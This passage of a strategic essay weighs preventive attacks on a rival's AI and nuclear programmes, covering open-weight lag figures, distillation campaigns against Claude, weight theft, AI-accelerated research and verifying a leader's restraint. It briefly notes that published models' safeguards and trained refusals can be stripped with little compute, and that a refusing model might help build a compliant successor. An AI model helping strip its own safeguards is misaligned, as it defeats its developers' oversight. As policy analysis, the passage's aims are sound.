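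Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and the lag in cyberattack skills in October at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap when the test questions were private.

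| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks, 17-benchmark analysis | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 17-benchmark analysis | 8–10 months |

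The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar problems, because developers can't train it on questions they haven't seen. An attacker worried about a particular skill should also look at tests of that skill, since general scores understate how far open models lag in cyber operations. The gap shows no clear trend, as AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber since 2025, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

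### Learning from a rival's outputs

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

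The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of such campaigns.

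Anthropic competes with these companies, and the American government has its own reasons to play down Chinese skill. Their accounts give good reason to think that large-scale distillation took place, but they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. Distillation does not copy the weights, so a company using it still needs its own capable model, as well as engineers and chips to train that model on the outputs it collects.

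Distillation matters to a state considering an attack because it carries knowledge across borders through ordinary use of a commercial product. The agencies describe Chinese companies sending requests through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries, and switching routes when a provider blocks one. Bombing one customer's data centre would not recover the answers it had already collected and shared. The leading company can interfere more directly, such as by blocking accounts or by subtly altering its answers to suspected distillers, as the agencies recommend. It can also keep a model off the market so that outsiders have no answers to learn from.

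### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing the weights of one of the most advanced models. This is only modestly reassuring, because a spy would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed the theft might not announce it.

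The defences are too weak to rule out such a theft. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from December that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below the third of five security levels that RAND defined for protecting weights. A company at that level should keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. A state planning to destroy a rival's model therefore has to consider that another government may already have a copy without the attacker or the rival knowing.

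### Public models and unreleased ones

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, an attacker could in principle have destroyed the model by finding and destroying every copy. Now, even if an attacker destroyed every computer Moonshot owns, people elsewhere would go on running Kimi. AISI points out that users can also remove a published model's safeguards.

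Attacking before publication would have done little more to keep that level of ability out of everyone's hands. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese and American open models are about three months apart, so another developer would probably have published something similar within a few months. As with Iran, such a short delay is worth very little.

Removing one country's users of a public model does not help much either. Suppose a million people can run the model and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster with it. The total risk of disaster is 9.5%. A war that somehow removed 100,000 of those people would cut it to 8.6%. The reduction would be smaller if the war made anyone more likely to want revenge.

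A public model is less worrying to a declining state that fears one rival's strength, because the declining state can download it too. The rival gains an advantage only if it has more chips or uses them better. The declining state can't download an unreleased model, and perhaps a handful of companies have models at the most advanced level. Lag figures based on public releases leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did, so open models are probably more than 93 days behind the true frontier.

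An attack on an unreleased model could therefore take away something only the rival has, if it comes before anyone copies the weights elsewhere. But if others would have caught up in four months, preventing the rival's lead is worth only about 0.10 in the running example. The attack could be worth far more if the rival would have used those months to build a lasting lead, for instance by having the model speed up work on its successor. A government that believed this would have to act on a guess about a model it had never seen, and a second laboratory might have one just as good.

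## What can turn a delay into a lasting result

In the delay calculation, an attack preserves the old terms for only a few more periods. Defenders of such attacks often reply that this can be enough, because something may settle the matter in that time. The declining state might gain an advantage that its rival's later rise cannot undo, take control of what the rival does with its knowledge, or reach a bargain that both sides have reason to keep.

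### What the extra time is worth

Suppose that in each period of the delay there is a chance h that one of these changes occurs. The chance that none occurs in T periods is (1 − h)^T, so the delay leads to a lasting result with probability

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h is 20%, a one-period delay succeeds 20% of the time and a five-period delay 67% of the time.

In the running example, the declining state loses 0.32 per period after the shift, and a permanent stop is worth 2.88 to it. If a lasting change comes in time, the state avoids the whole loss. If not, its losses begin after T periods, as before. With δ at 0.9, the attack is therefore worth

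2.88 × [1 − δ^T(1 − h)^T].

| Chance of a lasting change per period (h) | Chance within five periods | Value of a five-period delay | Break-even delay if the attack costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.18 | 7 periods |
| 2% | 10% | 1.34 | 6 periods |
| 5% | 23% | 1.56 | 5 periods |
| 10% | 41% | 1.88 | 4 periods |
| 20% | 67% | 2.32 | 3 periods |

The best answer to the claim that delay is futile is that something may happen during the delay to make its result lasting. Even a 5% chance of this in each period makes a five-period delay worth the losses from the attack.

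But h is easy to overstate, because it should include only changes that depend on the delay. If a coup would end the rival's programme just as surely after the weapon was finished, the chance of a coup is no reason to attack first. An attack can also make the hoped-for change less likely. Suppose the rival is three periods from its weapon, and in each period there is a 20% chance that its government falls or gives up the programme. Without an attack, the chance that this happens before the weapon is finished is 49%. If an attack doubles the time to six periods but also rallies people behind the government, halving the chance in each period to 10%, the total chance falls slightly, to 47%.

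### Can a short lead in AI become permanent?

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but never used it to disarm the Soviet Union. A state can make a temporary lead permanent only by acting while it is ahead, and its government may be unable or unwilling to take the action required.

Artificial intelligence might be different, because AI can help to develop better AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.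 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Work without clear right answers may have sped up less.

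In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Progress comes from more compute and better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need compute. In a simple model where work and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes nine times as much research work. Cotra suggests the true figure may now be about ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

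The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects advanced AI sooner than it did before, largely because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave the present acceleration a less than 4% chance, which is a reason to take fast progress seriously without putting much weight on exact dates.

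None of this proves that a lead in AI lasts. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and each one's progress doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first, and in the six months before the follower gets there, it makes as much progress as it used to make in twelve. This doubles the gap in capability. But the follower then speeds up too, and it still reaches each new level six months after the leader.

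Such a lead could still be decisive if the leader used those six months to do something irreversible. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance each quarter of finding a way to make its advantage permanent. With a six-month lead, it would have a 36% chance of finding one before the follower catches up. If an attack set the follower back another nine months, roughly the effect of losing all its chips if deliveries continued, the lead would be fifteen months and the chance would rise by 31 percentage points to 67%. If the quarterly chance were only 2%, the same attack would add fewer than six points.

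The lower figure seems more plausible when both sides have nuclear weapons, given Fearon's reasons for doubting that AI would make a disarming strike possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly says it is not at all clear that even sole possession of powerful AI would bring lasting dominance, though it accepts that a small lead in AI might compound into a large one.

The follower may also catch up by copying. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. China would then have the company's automated researchers as well as its product, but would still need a great deal of compute to run them and test their ideas. Anthropic evidently worries about smaller leaks too. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that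 could accelerate other developers.

An attack would do nothing to stop such leaks, and the attacker could lose its lead. If retaliation destroyed enough of the leader's data centres to set it back nine months as well, the two sides would again be six months apart.

### Why preventive wars grow

A declining state that cannot count on using a delay well may try to control its rival instead. Dan Reiter argues in *How Wars End* (2009) that some governments refuse to negotiate, even when a war is going badly, because they expect the enemy to break any peace agreement after using it to recover. They may then fight for absolute victory, which removes the enemy's ability to break its word. Reiter cites Britain's decision to fight on in 1940 as an example. He adds that governments often settle for less when absolute victory would require too great a sacrifice, as the United States did in Korea after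 China intervened.

In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger finds that wars over large expected power shifts tend to be unusually long and destructive. They can also change the other side's aims. A state that suffers a preventive attack may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature, rather than afraid of decline, and that no agreement with the attacker's present government is safe. Paraguay went to war in 1864 partly because it feared Brazil's growing influence in the region. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay kept fighting until they killed Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, in 1870. By then, a large part of the country's population had died.

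K may therefore be very uncertain in the delay calculation. A government that plans a raid to gain five years could start a war that its opponent will refuse to end until that government is overthrown.

### Controlling knowledge without removing it

Control can be worthwhile even if it has to continue indefinitely. In the running example, a permanent stop is worth 2.88 and the attack costs 1.5, which leaves 1.38. Permanent control is therefore worthwhile if it costs up to about 0.15 per period, nearly half of the loss it prevents. But if the victor will lose interest after seven periods and the loser will then need two more to rearm, the war delays the shift by only nine periods, and control is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.06 per period.

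| | Germany after 1919 | West Germany and Japan after 1945 | Iraq, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victors controlled | Size of the army, types of weapon, the Rhineland | The whole government, then security through alliances | Weapons sites, nuclear materials, imports |
| How long control lasted | Inspectors until 1927, troops until 1930 | Occupation until 1952 in Japan and 1955 in West Germany, with American troops afterwards | Inspectors until 1998 and again in 2002–03, sanctions until 2003 |
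| Cost after the war | Fairly low, but the Allies disagreed about enforcement | Years of occupation, then garrisons and a promise to defend both countries | Air patrols, occasional strikes, and sanctions that hurt civilians |
| What happened to the knowledge | German firms and officers kept it in use abroad | Engineers used it for civilian work | Scientists kept it, but it faded |

After the First World War, Germany maintained its skills in building and using banned weapons by working in other countries. German shipyards set up a design office in the Netherlands that produced submarines for foreign navies, and German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Germany launched its first new submarine in June 1935, the same month Britain agreed to let it have them. The controls had greatly reduced the number of German weapons but had done much less to lengthen the time Germany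 would need to rebuild them.

The victors of 1945 also tried to restrict research. In Japan, American troops broke up the cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear physics, and the occupation authorities banned work on aircraft until 1952. But the engineers remained, and some who had designed warplanes later worked on Japan's first bullet train. West Germany later helped found Urenco, the European company whose centrifuge designs A.Q. Khan took to Pakistan. Both countries eventually knew far more about nuclear technology than they had during the war, but their new governments and alliances gave them little reason to want a bomb.

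West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the clearest evidence that war can halt a rise that depends on knowledge, but that result came at the end of the most destructive war in history. It also required the victors to give both countries protection, trade and, in time, a respected place among their former enemies. After 1919, Germany had instead faced reparations and a treaty that most Germans hated.

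Changing a government by force often turns out badly. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2021) finds that such interventions make civil war more likely and seldom improve relations between the two countries. However, *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) found that peace between the former enemies lasted longer after wars in which the victor imposed a new government. Killing a leader is a much smaller change than replacing a government. Iran's political system survived the death of Ali Khamenei, and his successors still control whatever is left of the nuclear programme.

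Under the terms that ended the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq destroyed the main weapons sites and removed the highly enriched uranium without an occupation, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power. They couldn't remove what people knew, or find every document. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, buried drawings and sample parts in his garden in Baghdad, where they stayed until he handed them to the Americans in 2003.

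Even so, Iraq did not restart the programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed since 1991. The decline fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that skill fades when nobody practises it, and it took years rather than generations.

The inspectors' success was hard to recognise at the time because they could describe what they had destroyed but could not prove that nothing else existed. The Stimson Center cites Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea as evidence that hidden work is the main difficulty for nuclear inspection.

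Inspectors would face the same problem with AI, and it would be worse because a hidden copy of a model is useful to anyone with enough chips, while buried centrifuge drawings are useless without a factory. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared data centre but could still miss such a copy. And no state could occupy a nuclear-armed rival to monitor its laboratories.

### When a deal is possible

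The remaining possibility is negotiation during the delay. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe ask when one state can persuade another to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. They find that a deal is possible only if the two would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict.

The running example shows why. If the declining state would never attack, a finished weapon would move 0.32 per period from it to its rival. The rival would not give up the weapon for less than roughly what the declining state stands to lose, so a deal would leave neither better off.

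Suppose the declining state would otherwise attack, at a cost of 1.5, to gain a ten-period delay. If the rival agreed never to build the weapon, the declining state could give it up to 0.28 per period and still do better than by attacking. The rival would accept anything above 0.11, which is what a weapon delayed by ten periods is worth to it, and would accept less if the attack also did it other damage. Any payment between those amounts is better for both, because it avoids the cost of the attack.

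Spaniel (2019) finds another source of savings, which is avoiding the expense of the weapons programme. In his model, a rival does not build if it faces a believable threat of war or if the weapon would be too expensive. Between these cases, the declining state offers immediate concessions and the rival does not build in return. The arrangement lasts because the rival could start building if the concessions stopped. This may apply better to nuclear weapons than to copied knowledge, since a rival saves almost nothing by agreeing not to copy a file.

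Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. Sanctions alone can enforce an early deal because the programme is worth little at that stage. A late deal has to offer more because the rival is giving up a weapon it nearly has, but the threat of immediate war enforces the deal. In between, the programme is probably too valuable for sanctions to restrain and not advanced enough to make the threat of an immediate attack believable. A government that expects a generous late offer will also refuse an early one and keep building.

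They report that past deals of this kind support these predictions. The American agreement with North Korea in 1994 looks like a late deal. The United States had considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, and North Korea then froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment with centrifuge technology from Khan. It tested a bomb in 2006, so the agreement also proved to be a delay.

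The 2015 agreement with Iran probably gained at least as much time as the later bombing, with far less harm, and it let inspectors see what Iran was doing while it lasted. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. American agencies estimated that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 gained three months, though that estimate also covers the time needed to build the weapon. Many of the agreement's limits had end dates, however, and it began to fall apart after the United States withdrew in 2018.

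If Bas and Coe are right, an attack can make a bargain harder to reach. A raid on a nearly finished programme might push it back into the middle range, where neither side can offer terms the other would trust. A raid that sends the programme back to the beginning could make an early deal possible, unless the rival would rather wait for better terms. In their 2016 article, Bas and Coe also find that policies meant to delay nuclear programmes or monitor them more closely can encourage states to start one.

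### Promises by the leading AI state

In a nuclear deal, the rising state promises not to build the weapon. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider a leading AI state, in their case the United States, that develops the capability but promises not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. They use Fearon's and Powell's work to explain why such a promise would be hard to believe.

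Suppose an aggressive leader would gain V from dominating its rival and would face a penalty of m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. A damaged reputation is a common penalty, but it may mean little to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Spending money on a peaceful gesture doesn't help either. Once the leader has spent the money, its incentives are the same as before, and an aggressive leader has more reason than a peaceful one to make the gesture, because it gains more from avoiding an attack. The government could also change its mind, or voters could replace it.

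Partial reassurance may still be enough, because the rival has several reasons to doubt that the worst will happen. For that, an overwhelming advantage must be possible, the leader must achieve it, and the leader must be willing to use it. Suppose the rival thinks each of these is 80% likely. The chance of all three is then 0.8³, or 51%. With 2.88 at stake, the rival expects to lose 1.47, so an attack that would lose it 1.5 is not worthwhile even if it is certain to work. The promise also has to hold only until the rival catches up or the two sides reach a better arrangement.

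Verification is the hardest part, because the leader would have to show both that its known models can't or won't help to attack the rival and that it has no other powerful models. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training with little compute. Even a model that keeps refusing might help to build a successor that complies. The leader could also show inspectors a restricted copy while keeping an unrestricted one elsewhere. Inspectors couldn't rule out hidden copies by counting files, so they would have to track large amounts of compute, and the leader would worry that the inspectors might learn how to build better models.

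*Demonstrating Restraint* describes one idea that avoids part of this problem, though it calls the idea speculative and politically unlikely today. The leader could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the leader attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This works because chips, unlike weights, exist in only one place. It would require that the chips be worth more to the leader than domination, and that the leader couldn't recapture them before the host acted. The leader would also have to refrain from building an equal number at home, though building them would take time and be much harder to hide than a copied file.
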